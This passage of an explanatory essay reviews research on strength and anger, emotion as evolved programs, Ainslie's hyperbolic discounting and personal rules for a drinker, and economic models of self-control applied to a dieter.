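Among the 125 men in the second sample, strength correlated with the same measures at between 0.23 and 0.37, and with a sense of entitlement at 0.31. Women's strength did not predict their anger. A correlation of 0.38 means differences in strength statistically account for about 14 per cent of the variation in anger, so many strong men do not anger easily.

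Later results are mixed. The Edinburgh thesis measured 82 men and 65 women with body scans and strength tests, and found no link between these measurements and verbal or physical aggression. A sample of 82 men would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about 80% of the time, so the result is evidence against a moderate effect, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

Price, Dunn and colleagues, in *Anthropometric Correlates of Human Anger*, scanned the bodies of 118 people, mostly students at an English university. They found few of the effects reported in the original study. They then excluded the 27 participants older than 23, to bring the ages closer to those in that study. Among the remaining 40 men, upper-body size correlated at 0.43 with proneness to anger but did not significantly predict a history of fighting. This is weak support for the prediction, because choosing a subgroup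 after a disappointing first analysis makes a chance result more likely. Price and colleagues suggest that the prediction may not hold beyond student age.

The results for women are weaker still. Women who thought themselves attractive reported more anger on two of the three measures, but the scanner's measurements of their bodies were mostly unrelated to their anger. This is a problem for the theory, which holds that a woman's bargaining power depends on how attractive other people find her. Confidence could explain both a woman's high opinion of her looks and her readiness to complain.

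*Physical strength, fighting ability, and aggressiveness in adolescents* reports that, among 288 Spanish teenagers, fighting ability was linked to anger only in males aged 17 and 18. This fits a pattern in which the link is strongest around the start of adulthood, though nobody predicted that pattern from the theory in advance. Data from the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, are among the better evidence because they do not rely on self-reports. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* reports that, in both sexes, stronger Aka were known among their peers for getting angry, and those known for anger were also known for violence.

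Even a reliable correlation between strength and anger wouldn't show that the link evolved. A strong boy may find on the playground that losing his temper gets results, and a general capacity for learning would then be enough to make him an angrier man. Or a man who enjoys confrontation may take up weightlifting.

Sell, Hone and Pound (2012), in *The Importance of Physical Strength to Human Males*, offer two kinds of evidence for a more specialized mechanism. The first is that upper-body strength matters most in fights, and chest strength predicted anger better than leg strength did, with standardized coefficients of 0.33 and 0.02. But the chest result had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual cutoff for statistical significance, and men who train for appearance often favour their upper bodies anyway.

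The second is that stronger men are keener on military force in disputes between countries, where their own muscles affect nothing. Sell, Hone and Pound argue that such attitudes follow the payoffs of ancestral life, when a man's strength and that of his allies did affect who won. They also report that action stars believe more in the usefulness of war than other Hollywood actors do. The learning explanation has an answer to this as well, since a man who has often won by force may simply generalize from experience. (Action stars also spend their careers in stories where force works.)

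### Are there such programs at all?

Some psychologists deny that fear and anger are evolved programs. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known of them, argues that the brain constructs each emotion from general ingredients, including bodily sensations and learned concepts. On her view, a pounding heart can become fear, anger or excitement, depending on how the brain interprets it. If she is right, there are no separate fear and anger programs to take turns in control.

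The experiments on ruined scarves and similar offences count against the view that each culture invents its own triggers for anger, because the pattern was the same among students and Shuar villagers. But they help less with this dispute than they might seem to, because people in every society have to work out who values them. A general learner in any society could conclude that a friend who ruins someone's scarf to avoid reaching for a napkin doesn't care much about them, and could learn to call the resulting feeling anger.

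If each emotion is a distinct program, each might produce its own pattern of bodily responses, which would provide a better test. Righi and Silva Júnior list a faster heartbeat, higher blood pressure and tenser muscles for anger, but running for a bus produces all three. Cosmides and Tooby can reply that their theory does not imply one bodily pattern for each everyday emotion word. A frightened person's heart should race before flight and may slow down before hiding. If "fear" covers several programs, an average over all frightened people would blur the differences between those programs.

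The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. A theorist who can add a new kind of fear for each unexpected pulse rate has the same problem as one who adds a new agent for each unexplained act. To avoid this, researchers would have to predict which changes go together in which situation. They might predict that people who have just noticed a stalker will hear rustling better and recall hiding places faster, and that people equally aroused by exercise will do neither. General arousal would not easily explain that difference, although a person's learned concept of a stalker might.

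The dispute matters less for the unity of the mind than for the science of emotion, because on either view a frightened person attends to and wants different things than a calm person does.

### Calm choices and frightened ones

Coordination makes behaviour more consistent while a situation lasts. A person hiding from a predator doesn't get up to look for a snack, then hide again, then try to sleep. An observer who saw the person only while they were afraid could predict most of their behaviour by treating them as a single agent who values safety far above everything else.

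Problems arise when the situation changes. Suppose a woman would pay up to £60 a month for a burglar alarm on nights when she is frightened, but only up to £20 when she is calm, though her estimate of the chance of a burglary is the same in both moods. A salesman who knew this could sell her a month's cover for £50 on a bad night and buy it back for £30 the next morning. She would accept both deals, end up without an alarm and lose £20, and he could do it again the next time she was afraid. Like the car buyer, she is a money pump, in her case because the amount she will pay changes with her mood.

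The diner who preferred lamb before dinner and coffee after it also seemed inconsistent until we took her appetite into account. Taking the woman's fear into account resolves her inconsistency in the same way if the alarm relieves an unpleasant feeling, because on a frightened night it gives her peace of mind as well as protection. It doesn't if fear has changed only the weight she puts on avoiding a burglary, because an alarm doesn't prevent more burglaries when its owner is afraid, whereas food does more for a body that is hungry.

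Fear can also change plans. A walker who has read that standing still in front of a bear is safer may firmly intend to do so, then run when the bear appears. If the bear was closer or angrier than expected, running could be a sensible response to new information. But if the walker had foreseen everything about the encounter except the strength of the fear, the change of mind is inconsistent over time in the same way as the dieter's.

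Selection need not remove this inconsistency between calm and frightened choices. In Cosmides and Tooby's theory, it favours the configuration that worked best on average in each kind of ancestral situation, and a configuration can be good for escaping lions even if it also leads a person to buy things she later regrets. Merging fear with the programs it controls would not help either, because an animal must be able to sleep on nights when no lion comes. If rivals could profit from switching a person's moods on and off, as the alarm salesman does, inconsistency would harm her, and selection might then favour bringing calm and frightened choices closer together.

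## A drinker who resolves to stop

Fear changed what the woman with the burglar alarm was willing to pay, but a drinker can change his mind just as completely when little changes except the time of day. Scott-Kakures, in his review of *Breakdown of Will*, quotes the journals of the American novelist John Cheever, who would wake at three in the morning full of guilt and disgusted by drink. "And yet each noon I reach for the whiskey bottle," he wrote. This went on for years, so Cheever had plenty of information about what whiskey did to him.

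In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes motives as interests that persist by obtaining reward. He calls his theory picoeconomics because it applies the economics of competition and bargaining within a single person. In Cheever's case, one interest gets its reward from whiskey and another from a productive evening. Which is stronger depends on how far away the whiskey is.

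### How delay changes a preference

Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, uses this formula for the present value of a delayed reward:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose a drink at eight o'clock on Friday evening is worth 50 units to a drinker. Staying sober is worth 90, but he gets that reward a day later. If k is 1 per day, the two options have these values as Friday evening approaches:

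| Time until the drink | Drinking | Staying sober |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6.25 | 10 |
| 1 day | 25 | 30 |
| 6 hours | 40 | 40 |
| None | 50 | 45 |

The drinker sincerely prefers sobriety all week, including at lunch on Friday. At two in the afternoon he is indifferent between sobriety and drinking, and by eight he prefers the drink. This is a preference reversal, a switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as the sooner one approaches.

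The standard economic model produces no such switch. It uses exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value for every day of delay. If value halves each day, the drink beats sobriety by 50 to 45 on Friday evening, and it also wins a week earlier, by 0.39 to 0.35. If a reward keeps 60 per cent of its value each day, sobriety wins by 54 to 50 on Friday and at every earlier moment. An exponential discounter would either drink without ever having planned not to, or stay sober without effort, and would have no use for resolutions. (Many economists use a compromise in which rewards that are not immediate lose an extra fixed share of their value.)

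Ainslie reports that the hyperbola fits choices better than the exponential curve in most experiments with people and animals. But when individual adults chose between sums of money, the exponential curve fitted about half of them better. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that people are born with steep curves and have to learn a banker's patience. Infants and animals do discount steeply, which supports him. His argument also makes the theory harder to disprove, though, because any adult who fits the exponential curve can be counted as someone who has learned to compensate.

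A more familiar explanation of reversals, that appetite surges when a temptation is close, does not seem to account for all of them. Ainslie often asks a room full of people whether they would prefer a cheque for $100 now or one for $200 in three years, and more than half take the $100. When he offers $100 in six years or $200 in nine, virtually everyone waits for the $200. The prospect of immediate cash might excite people, but reversals also occur when neither reward is immediate. People who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six, and a payment a year away seems unlikely to arouse any appetite.

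The curve can't explain every change of mind either. *Restricting Temptations* describes a task in which people could choose a larger, later reward and then switch to a smaller one at any time during the wait. The formula predicts that nobody would switch, because the smaller reward was always immediately available and so kept the same value, while the larger one gained value as it came closer. Yet in two studies, with 58 and 20 participants, a substantial number of choices for the larger reward ended in a switch, and switching was more common when the delay was longer. Boredom, doubt or a growing appetite might explain the switching.

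### Commitment in pigeons and people

An animal whose preferences reverse predictably could gain by removing the smaller, earlier reward while it still prefers the larger one. Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, offered pigeons two seconds of access to grain at once, or four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The pigeons always took the smaller meal. The experimenters then gave them an earlier choice between keeping both options and having only the larger meal. When the options were a short time away, the pigeons kept both and later took the smaller meal. When the options were further away, they chose to have only the larger meal.

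In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) tested whether pigeons would take a separate action to prevent a later temptation. A bird got a small amount of food immediately if it pecked a key, or a larger amount later if it refrained. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour that prevented the tempting option from appearing if a bird pecked it early enough. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked it. They left it alone when it did not remove the temptation, so they were not simply pecking at anything that lit up. Seven birds never learned to use the key, but three are enough to show that precommitment doesn't require a concept of willpower or a wish to please the experimenter.

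People also vary in how well they anticipate their own reversals. In an experiment described in *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals*, participants could commit to a larger, later reward 28 days before the final decision. Non-smokers committed more often when they were at greater risk of changing their minds. Smokers committed about as often overall, but their choices depended significantly less on that risk.

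A person who precommits may have a single valuation system that discounts hyperbolically, or several competing systems. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, favour the second explanation, a distributed system whose parts discount at different rates. For example, a reward might keep 95 per cent of its value for each day of delay in a patient system and 10 per cent in an impatient one. Both systems discount exponentially, and the drinker acts on the average of their valuations. On Friday evening the drink is valued at 50 and sobriety at about 47, but a week earlier sobriety is valued at about 30 and the drink at about 17.

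Together the two systems are inconsistent, although each is consistent on its own. The couple looking for a flat stayed consistent because the weights on their scores never changed. The drinker's impatient system has almost no influence a week ahead but half the influence once the glass is on the table. With a suitable range of discount rates, the average of many such systems is exactly the hyperbola, so we can't tell from a drinker's choices alone whether he has one valuing mechanism or many.

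*It will be worth it, in the end* explains preference reversals by limited foresight, without a hyperbolic curve or rival systems. In its model, Alice looks only a limited distance into the future, and looking further takes effort. When bacon is close, she sees all of its pleasure but not all of the benefit of carrots, so she chooses bacon. When the choice is far enough away, both outcomes fit within her view, and she chooses carrots.

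### Deciding for many Fridays at once

Hyperbolic discounting also suggests a remedy. Suppose the drinker faces the same choice every Friday and decides for several Fridays together, with the first drink already in front of him. The second Friday adds 50/8, or 6.25, to the value of drinking and 90/9, or 10, to the value of staying sober.

| Fridays decided together | Always drinking | Always staying sober |
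|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 56.25 | 55 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 60.6 |

When the choice covers three Fridays together, sobriety has the higher total value even though the first drink is available immediately. Offering choices together in this way is usually called bundling. The totals assume that the value of a series is the sum of the discounted values of its rewards. Stein and Madden (2021) call this an additive model in *Choice bundling, unpacked*.

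With exponential discounting, bundling doesn't change the preference. Each extra Friday increases both totals by the same proportion, so if drinking is worth 50 and sobriety 45 on one Friday, the ratio is the same over ten. But a hyperbolic curve flattens out at long delays, so distant rewards keep more of their value. Ainslie compares the two curves for rewards that arrive ten time units apart, and sets their steepness so that the next reward is worth 1 on both. Four rewards together are then worth 1.11 on the exponential curve and 2.15 on the hyperbola.

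The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the prediction on students in 2001. They used an auction to find a smaller, immediate sum that each student slightly preferred to a larger sum a week later, and then presented the choice five times. According to Ainslie, students who had to decide for all five occasions at the start chose the larger sums much more often than those who decided each week. The pattern was the same with slices of pizza in place of money.

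Students may choose what they think a sensible person would choose, but that would not explain how rats choose. Ainslie and John Monterosso let rats choose between a smaller amount of sugar water soon and a larger amount later. They set the amounts so that the rats were nearly indifferent between the two options. The rats chose the larger amount more often when a single choice determined the next three trials than when they chose on every trial.

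In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues gave 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers four choices between sums of money, two weeks apart. Some participants chose freely each time, and others were bound by their first choice. A third group chose freely, but the experimenters suggested that they think of each decision as part of a series. Smokers became more patient both when they were bound and when they only received the suggestion, and the effect grew with experience. Non-smokers showed neither effect. The researchers had expected non-smokers to benefit less because they already think in series, but that explanation is slightly at odds with Kirby and Guastello's finding in ordinary students. The result also needs repeating, because the 30 smokers were spread over three conditions.

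Participants who were bound by their first choice had a form of outside commitment, so those who only received a suggestion provide a better test of willpower. Kirby and Guastello told a similar group of students that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students were more patient than those who chose freely and less patient than those who were bound. This is fairly good evidence that thinking about future choices can affect a present one, though the effects in such experiments have not been dramatic.

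Other researchers have proposed the opposite, that people exercise less self-control when they see a choice as one of a series. Someone deciding between a tasty breakfast and a healthy one may choose the tasty one today, presumably because there will be another chance to eat well tomorrow. The drinker can use the same reasoning to drink tonight and plan to stop tomorrow.

### Each drink as a test case

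On Friday evening, staying sober on all three Fridays is worth 60.6 to the drinker. Drinking tonight and staying sober on the next two is worth 50 + 10 + 5.6, or 65.6. Drinking "just this once" is therefore worth more than either a life of sobriety or a life of drinking. The same calculation will give the same result next Friday, and a drinker who follows it every week will never stop.

Ainslie answers that the drinker can't count on those later Fridays if he drinks tonight. He has to predict what he will do, and his most recent behaviour is some of the best evidence he has, so he treats tonight's choice as a test case. Ainslie calls a resolution such as "no drinking on weekdays" a personal rule. It holds as long as breaking it would destroy the drinker's expectation of keeping it in future.

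In Ainslie's view, the drinker's successive selves are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if both had stayed silent. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation because each can punish the other later. Next Friday's drinker can't punish tonight's, but if he sees that he drank the week before, he expects less from his resolution and has less to lose by drinking again. This affects tonight's drinker much as retaliation would.

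Ainslie demonstrated these incentives to a conference audience with an imaginary game show. He would go along the rows and ask each person to say "cooperate" or "defect". Anyone who defected would get a euro, and each time someone cooperated, everyone in the room would get ten cents. He would stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people had played.

In a game that ended after twenty players, each would have two euros if all had cooperated and one euro if all had defected. But each player gives up ninety cents by cooperating, which pays off only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. A player has reason to think her choice matters that much if she sees a long run of cooperation, but not if she sees mostly defections. When Ainslie and his colleagues tried the game with recovering addicts and real money, social pressure affected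 the players more than the payments did. In a two-person game on computers, defections did lasting damage that later cooperation could not fully repair.

Monterosso uses a thought experiment to isolate the role of expectation. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, so she has no reason to refuse this one. If the angel had instead promised she would never smoke again, the cigarette would be harmless, and she would again have no reason to refuse it. Abstaining is worth the effort only if her future smoking is still in doubt.

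How much doubt the drinker needs depends on how far ahead he looks. He loses 5 units by abstaining tonight, the difference between 50 and 45. Sobriety on the next two Fridays is worth about 6 units more to him now than drinking on them, so he should abstain tonight only if that raises his chance of staying sober on those Fridays by more than 83 percentage points. If he considers ten Fridays, counting tonight, the later gains come to about 13 units, and a rise of 39 points is enough. The rise is zero under either of the angel's promises.

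A rule is also easier to keep if the person can tell when he has broken it. Any drink breaks a rule against alcohol, but a dieter has to eat something, and one more potato is never obviously a lapse. In older figures that Ainslie cites, most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while about 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. This pattern fits his theory, but hunger may also explain it, since a clearer rule would not reduce the activity of a dieter's hunger neurons.

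### Four tactics

According to Scott-Kakures, Ainslie describes four tactics that a long-term interest can use while it is dominant. One is commitment from outside the mind. A spendthrift gives his wallet to his wife before a shopping trip, and a smoker tells everyone that she is quitting, so that a lapse would also humiliate her. Such measures require little sophistication, as the pigeons demonstrate, but people may look for ways around them. The smoker may start taking long drives in the country to smoke alone.

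Control of attention means looking away from the bottle or refusing to think about it, which Ainslie compares to holding one's breath. The tactic can help against a brief panic, but an addictive urge lasts for hours or days and forces the person to reconsider.

Control of emotion means stopping an appetite before it builds. In Ainslie's account, appetite and expectation reinforce each other. A drinker who half expects to give in begins to imagine the taste, and the growing appetite makes giving in more likely, which strengthens the appetite further. This process starts only when giving in is uncertain. Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days report no craving on the Sabbath, when they never smoke, and flight attendants report none during flights, which suggests that craving depends on more than the time since the last cigarette.

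Ainslie identifies willpower with the tactic of personal rules. They work without anyone else's help, even while the drinker looks at the glass and considers what he would be giving up.

### What rules cost

The most common drawback of personal rules is the rationalized exception. A recovering alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve is no sign of how she will behave the rest of the year. She could then reason the same way about her birthday, a friend's birthday, and Saturdays. An exception is safe only if she won't later see it as an excuse, which is hard to judge when she wants a drink. A rule also gives her a motive not to notice her lapses, so she may become less aware of what she is doing.

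Rules can also make people compulsive. When a choice matters more as a precedent than for its own sake, a person finds it harder to enjoy the present. She also comes to rely on criteria that are easy to check, such as her weight, instead of subtler ones that might serve her better. Ainslie links this pattern to miserliness, anorexia and, at the extreme, obsessive-compulsive personality disorder.

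If sobriety depends on a belief in future sobriety, a single drink can lead to a full relapse, which clinicians call the abstinence violation effect. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, cites an experiment that tested whether craving after a drink comes from the alcohol itself or from the belief that one has drunk it. Alcoholic volunteers received either alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same. Those who believed they had drunk alcohol felt craving, whether or not they had, and those who drank it unknowingly felt none. This supports Ainslie, although years of drinking could also have taught the volunteers to crave more whenever they thought they had started drinking.

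Ainslie describes an addict who has failed too many times as bankrupt, because she can no longer make herself a credible promise. On this view, heavier punishment helps less than policymakers expect, because the addict lacks trust in her own later choices. He sees the Alcoholics Anonymous advice to stay sober one day at a time as a way to restart the bargaining with a promise small enough for her to believe.

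### Does today's choice cause tomorrow's?

The philosopher Michael Bratman doubted that abstaining today gives anyone a reason to abstain tomorrow. A cough is evidence of a cold, but suppressing the cough doesn't cure the cold. If tonight's drink only reveals what kind of drinker a man is, refusing it would hide the evidence without changing his future. Scott-Kakures, who presses the objection, imagines the drinker thinking that because he abstained yesterday in the same circumstances, he will abstain today. This seems to be a prediction about himself, but he needs a reason to act.

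Ainslie can reply that tonight's choice also has an effect. The drinker will remember it, his memory will change what he expects of himself, and his expectations determine how much he has to lose next Friday. Each step causes the next in the ordinary way. On this account the comparison with a cough fails, because hearing himself cough does not make a patient's cold worse.

The reply explains how a record of sobriety could sustain itself, but not why the drinker should start paying attention to the record. If he expects his later selves to ignore tonight's choice, he has no reason to resist, and neither will they. Trust and mistrust are both stable, and the amounts and delays of the rewards don't determine which a person ends up with. Ainslie accepts this consequence and says that his theory means giving up the economist's aim of predicting a unique choice from a person's incentives.

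The bargain also depends on the drinker not knowing when his last opportunity to drink will come. If he knew which Friday would be his last, he would have no future abstinence to protect that night and would drink. On the Friday before, he would know that abstaining could not change the outcome a week later, so he would drink then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier Friday, back to tonight. Ainslie's game show avoided this problem by ending at an unpredictable point. Most drinkers don't know the date of their last opportunity either, though the problem does arise for someone who has resolved to stay sober only until the end of the month.

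Scott-Kakures also questions whether the theory explains weakness of will as philosophers usually understand it, in which a person reaches for the bottle while judging, at that moment, that he ought not to. Hyperbolic discounting describes someone who changes his mind, preferring sobriety in the morning and whiskey at noon. Ainslie responds that the judgement at noon is itself a weak personal rule, a failed attempt by the long-term interest to make drinking less attractive. This answer is ingenious, but it treats the drinker's belief about what is best as a bargaining position, and Cheever evidently took his belief to be true.

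### Resolve without bargaining

Few people who refuse a drink would say that they had bargained with anyone. Ainslie concedes that people usually can't report treating their choices as test cases, and that thought experiments such as the angel's draw the idea out more easily. The economists Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) tried to observe this reasoning directly by asking 200 adults to do long, boring tasks a week apart. Participants said beforehand how much they intended to do and how much they expected to. They showed little awareness that their behaviour in the first week would affect their expectations for the second. But they had no particular reason to exert self-control, so they may not have regarded their intentions as resolutions.

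Rival theories explain resolve without bargaining. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues compared willpower to a muscle that tires with use, because people who had worked at one unpleasant task gave up sooner on another. Later studies found that people who merely expected an unpleasant task also gave up sooner, which literal exhaustion can't explain. When researchers repeated the original experiments with better controls, the effect was small or absent. Bratman and others hold that a resolute person declines to reconsider. Many people keep resolutions this way, but some reconsider with the glass in front of them and still refuse.

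Brain research suggests that people can also resist an urge without changing how much they value anything. When researchers use magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the side of the frontal lobe, people choose smaller, sooner rewards more often, even though they value the rewards the same as before. The disrupted process looks like suppression, in which a person blocks an urge without weighing it against future Fridays. In a brain-imaging experiment that Ainslie describes, activity in the lateral frontal cortex often increased when people chose the later reward, but mostly in people whose choices wavered from trial to trial. He suggests that such effort makes up for an unreliable preference, and that stable preferences form in a calmer process that imaging has not yet detected. If so, bargaining is at most one part of what people call willpower.

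Someone who has been sober for twenty years may neither bargain nor suppress anything. Habit seems enough to explain this, but some habits break more easily than others. A commuter who takes another route on Tuesday will probably take the usual one on Wednesday. A man who skips his morning run without an excuse may find it harder to run the next day, but missing a run because of a storm does not have this effect. The theory of personal rules predicts this difference, because only an unexcused lapse is evidence about his future behaviour. The number of repetitions cannot explain it, since he has missed one run in either case.

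### Why evolution might produce this curve

Natural selection left animals with a curve that leads them to undo their own plans, and the reason is not obvious. Ainslie suggests that the curve is a basic feature of perception. People judge changes in brightness or weight in proportion to what was there before, and they may judge delays the same way, so that an extra day seems long when the alternative is immediate and trivial when the alternative is a year away. The curve may do most animals little harm. A squirrel doesn't have to value next winter's food to hoard, because instinct makes hoarding rewarding now. The curve is a problem for humans because they make plans that no instinct rewards.

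Risk gives another possible reason. Suppose an animal leaves food for later, and half of its hiding places are safe while in the other half thieves take half of the remaining food each day. On average 75 per cent of the food is left after one day, 62.5 per cent after two and 56 per cent after three. The daily loss falls from 25 per cent to 17 and then to 10, because food that has lasted a while is probably in a safe place. An animal that discounted for this risk would have a curve that was steep at first and flatter later. If the daily risk h could take any positive value, with an exponential distribution whose mean is k, the expected chance that a reward survives a delay D is exactly the hyperbola:

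∫ (1/k)e^(−h/k) e^(−hD) dh = 1/(1 + kD)

This is the same averaging that produced a hyperbola from many systems with different discount rates. It explains the shape of the curve, but not the reversals. An animal that finds its food still there after a week has learned that the hiding place is probably safe, and it ought to become more patient. If it updates its estimate of the risk correctly, the increase in patience exactly cancels the reversal, and it keeps to its original plan. It would reverse its choice only if it started each decision as though it had learned nothing, perhaps because its ancestors did well enough with a fixed rule. Pigeons in a laboratory behave roughly like that, though their grain is not at risk of theft.

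Neither explanation gives a reason to expect the drinker's two interests to merge. In Ainslie's theory, reward selects among interests during a person's life somewhat as reproduction selects among animals, and an interest in whiskey can persist as long as whiskey sometimes rewards it. An interest that is never rewarded in a particular setting tends to fade there, as the smokers' craving does on the Sabbath, though the craving can return on Sunday.

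## A dieter and a dessert menu

A dieter picks a restaurant because it serves no dessert. Like the locked refrigerator, her choice is puzzling because a consistent chooser could ignore any desserts on the menu. She avoids the temptation in advance, unlike the drinker who follows a personal rule and refuses the glass in front of him. Economists have built several models of a divided chooser to explain choices like hers.

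The same numbers can illustrate most of these models. Suppose dinner without dessert is worth 10 units to the dieter. Cake would add 3 units of pleasure at the table and subtract 9 units of health later, so dinner with cake is worth only 4.

### A planner and many doers

The economist Richard Thaler, writing for Chicago Booth, recalls dinner guests who were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews they had been eating. He and Hersh Shefrin developed a model to explain such reactions. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) describes a person as an organization with one planner and a separate doer for each period. Each doer controls what the person consumes in that period and cares about nothing else. The planner consumes nothing, and her utility depends on the satisfaction of all the doers. An unrestrained first doer would borrow against a lifetime's income and spend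 it all, leaving the later doers with nothing.

The planner can impose a rule that removes some of the doer's options, such as eating only where there is no dessert. She can also make the doer feel guilty, so that the doer wants less. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt strong enough to weaken the desire for another mouthful also spoils the earlier ones, so a dieter who controls herself this way eats less cake and enjoys it less. The planner adds guilt until any more would hurt tonight's doer more than it would help later ones. A rule needs no guilt, so it has an advantage even when guilt would succeed in restraining the doer.

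Rules are crude, however, and Shefrin and Thaler use the example of a bank to explain why people still accept them. The owner of a small bank judges loan applicants by credit score and interview. When he hires an employee who is just as good at interviewing, he may drop the interviews, because the employee doesn't keep the profits and may be careless or dishonest. A person who can't trust her later selves has the same reason to prefer a rule to case-by-case judgement. This could explain why some students turned down subsidized loans at 3 per cent that they could have put in a savings account for a sure profit. A rule against borrowing costs them that profit but protects them from worse loans.

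In Shefrin and Thaler's model, the planner's preference is also the one that should win. A man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time has no reason to buy fish unless his earlier preference is somehow the right one. But if hunger and the smell of the kitchen always make him order more than he can eat, he would do well to phone in his order at three. Shefrin and Thaler give the planner's view the same authority as that early order. The planner's utility function is a single objective, but we can't use it to predict what the dieter will eat unless we also know what the doers want and how hard they are to control.

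### A game between dated selves

Robert Strotz, who began the economic study of precommitment in the 1950s, had no planner in his theory. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", each with preferences about the whole future. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, gave these selves the following utility function, leaving uncertainty aside:

U_t = u(c_t) + β[δu(c_{t+1}) + δ²u(c_{t+2}) + …]

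Here c_t is consumption in period t, and δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor. The number β, which is less than 1, reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. Economists call this beta-delta or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and find it easier to work with than Ainslie's curve. Two economists first devised it to describe how one generation cares about later ones.

If β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99, today's self regards a unit of value in two days as worth 0.99 units tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, that day's self regards it as worth only 0.59 units. Because no single objective describes all of these selves, Laibson treats a person as a series of players in a game. Each controls one period and chooses what she thinks is best, given what she expects the later players to do.

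Suppose the dieter's β is 0.3 and her δ is 1. In the morning, both the pleasure of the cake and the harm to her health are in the future, so the cake is worth 0.3 × (3 − 9), or −1.8. At the table, the pleasure is immediate, so the cake is worth 3 − 0.3 × 9, or 0.3. Because she expects in the morning that she will give in, she books the restaurant without dessert. If her β were 0.6, the cake would be worth −2.4 at the table. She would expect to refuse it, so she would have no reason to avoid the dessert menu.

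Laibson applied the model to saving. A pension or a house is hard to turn into cash, so it protects money from later selves. He reports that American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, more than two-thirds of it illiquid. This is weak evidence that people want to commit themselves, because they also buy houses to live in, and many pensions have tax advantages. The model more distinctively implies that easier borrowing can leave people worse off by giving later selves access to the savings. Laibson suggests that financial innovation may have contributed to the fall in American savings rates for this reason.

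### One utility function for menus

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the choice of restaurant without several selves. They assign utility to whole menus:

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maximums are over the dishes on menu A. The value u(x) is what dish x is worth to the dieter when it is the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. At the table she chooses the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting dish and the one she chooses.

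For the dieter, u is 10 for coffee and 4 for cake. Suppose v is 0 for coffee and 3 for cake.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 10 | 0 | 10 | Coffee |
| Coffee or cake | 10 | 3 | 7 | Coffee |
| Cake only | 7 | 3 | 4 | Cake |

She would refuse the cake, but she would give up as much as 3 units to avoid having to refuse it. If the cake's temptation rises to 8, its total becomes 12 and she eats it. The menu with both is then worth 12 − 8, or 4, the same as a menu with only cake. The formula therefore covers dieters who resist as well as those who give in. In one limiting case of Gul and Pesendorfer's model, people always give in to temptation and behave as Strotz's theory predicts.

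This dieter has one complete and transitive ranking of menus, which also satisfies a version of the independence condition. She doesn't change her mind between morning and evening. Her choice looked inconsistent only because we had left out the effort of refusing dessert.

Treating coffee beside cake as a different option from coffee alone is similar to the trick that got the car buyer out of her cycle, and a theorist could abuse it in the same way. Gul and Pesendorfer limit this with a condition called set betweenness. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the menu that combines them must rank no higher than A and no lower than B. Only the most tempting dish then matters as a temptation, so adding ice cream that is less tempting than the cake, and that she would not choose, should leave the menu's value at 7.

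Someone who finds a trolley with both cake and ice cream harder to resist than either dessert alone violates set betweenness, and someone whose cravings vary unpredictably may do so too. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge both possibilities but exclude them to stay close to standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness rules out plausible kinds of temptation. Merone, Suchy and Toussaert (2025), in *Multidimensional Temptation*, registered a field study that tests for both kinds of temptation by having people rank seven food menus.

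### A long-run self who pays for control

Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) returns to a divided person, with one long-run self and a new short-run self in each period. Both enjoy tonight's dinner equally, but only the long-run self cares about what follows. Before each decision, the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, though this reduces both selves' enjoyment. The short-run self then does what she prefers.

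The short-run self's response is predictable, so the long-run self can in effect choose any action if she pays what it costs to make the short-run self want it. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under fairly general assumptions, the game has the same solutions as a single maximization. Leaving out changes in the person's circumstances, the quantity to maximize is the discounted sum over all periods of

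u(a) − C(a)

where u(a) is the enjoyment that action a gives in that period without any self-control, and C(a) is the lowest cost of getting the short-run self to choose it.

Suppose refusing the cake lowers the value of dinner by the pleasure that the short-run self gives up, which is 3. Dinner is then worth 7 if cake is on the menu and she refuses it, 4 if she eats it, and 10 if there is no cake. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gave the same values. Two selves in conflict can therefore make the same choices as one person who dislikes temptation, and we can't tell from her choice of restaurant which description is right.

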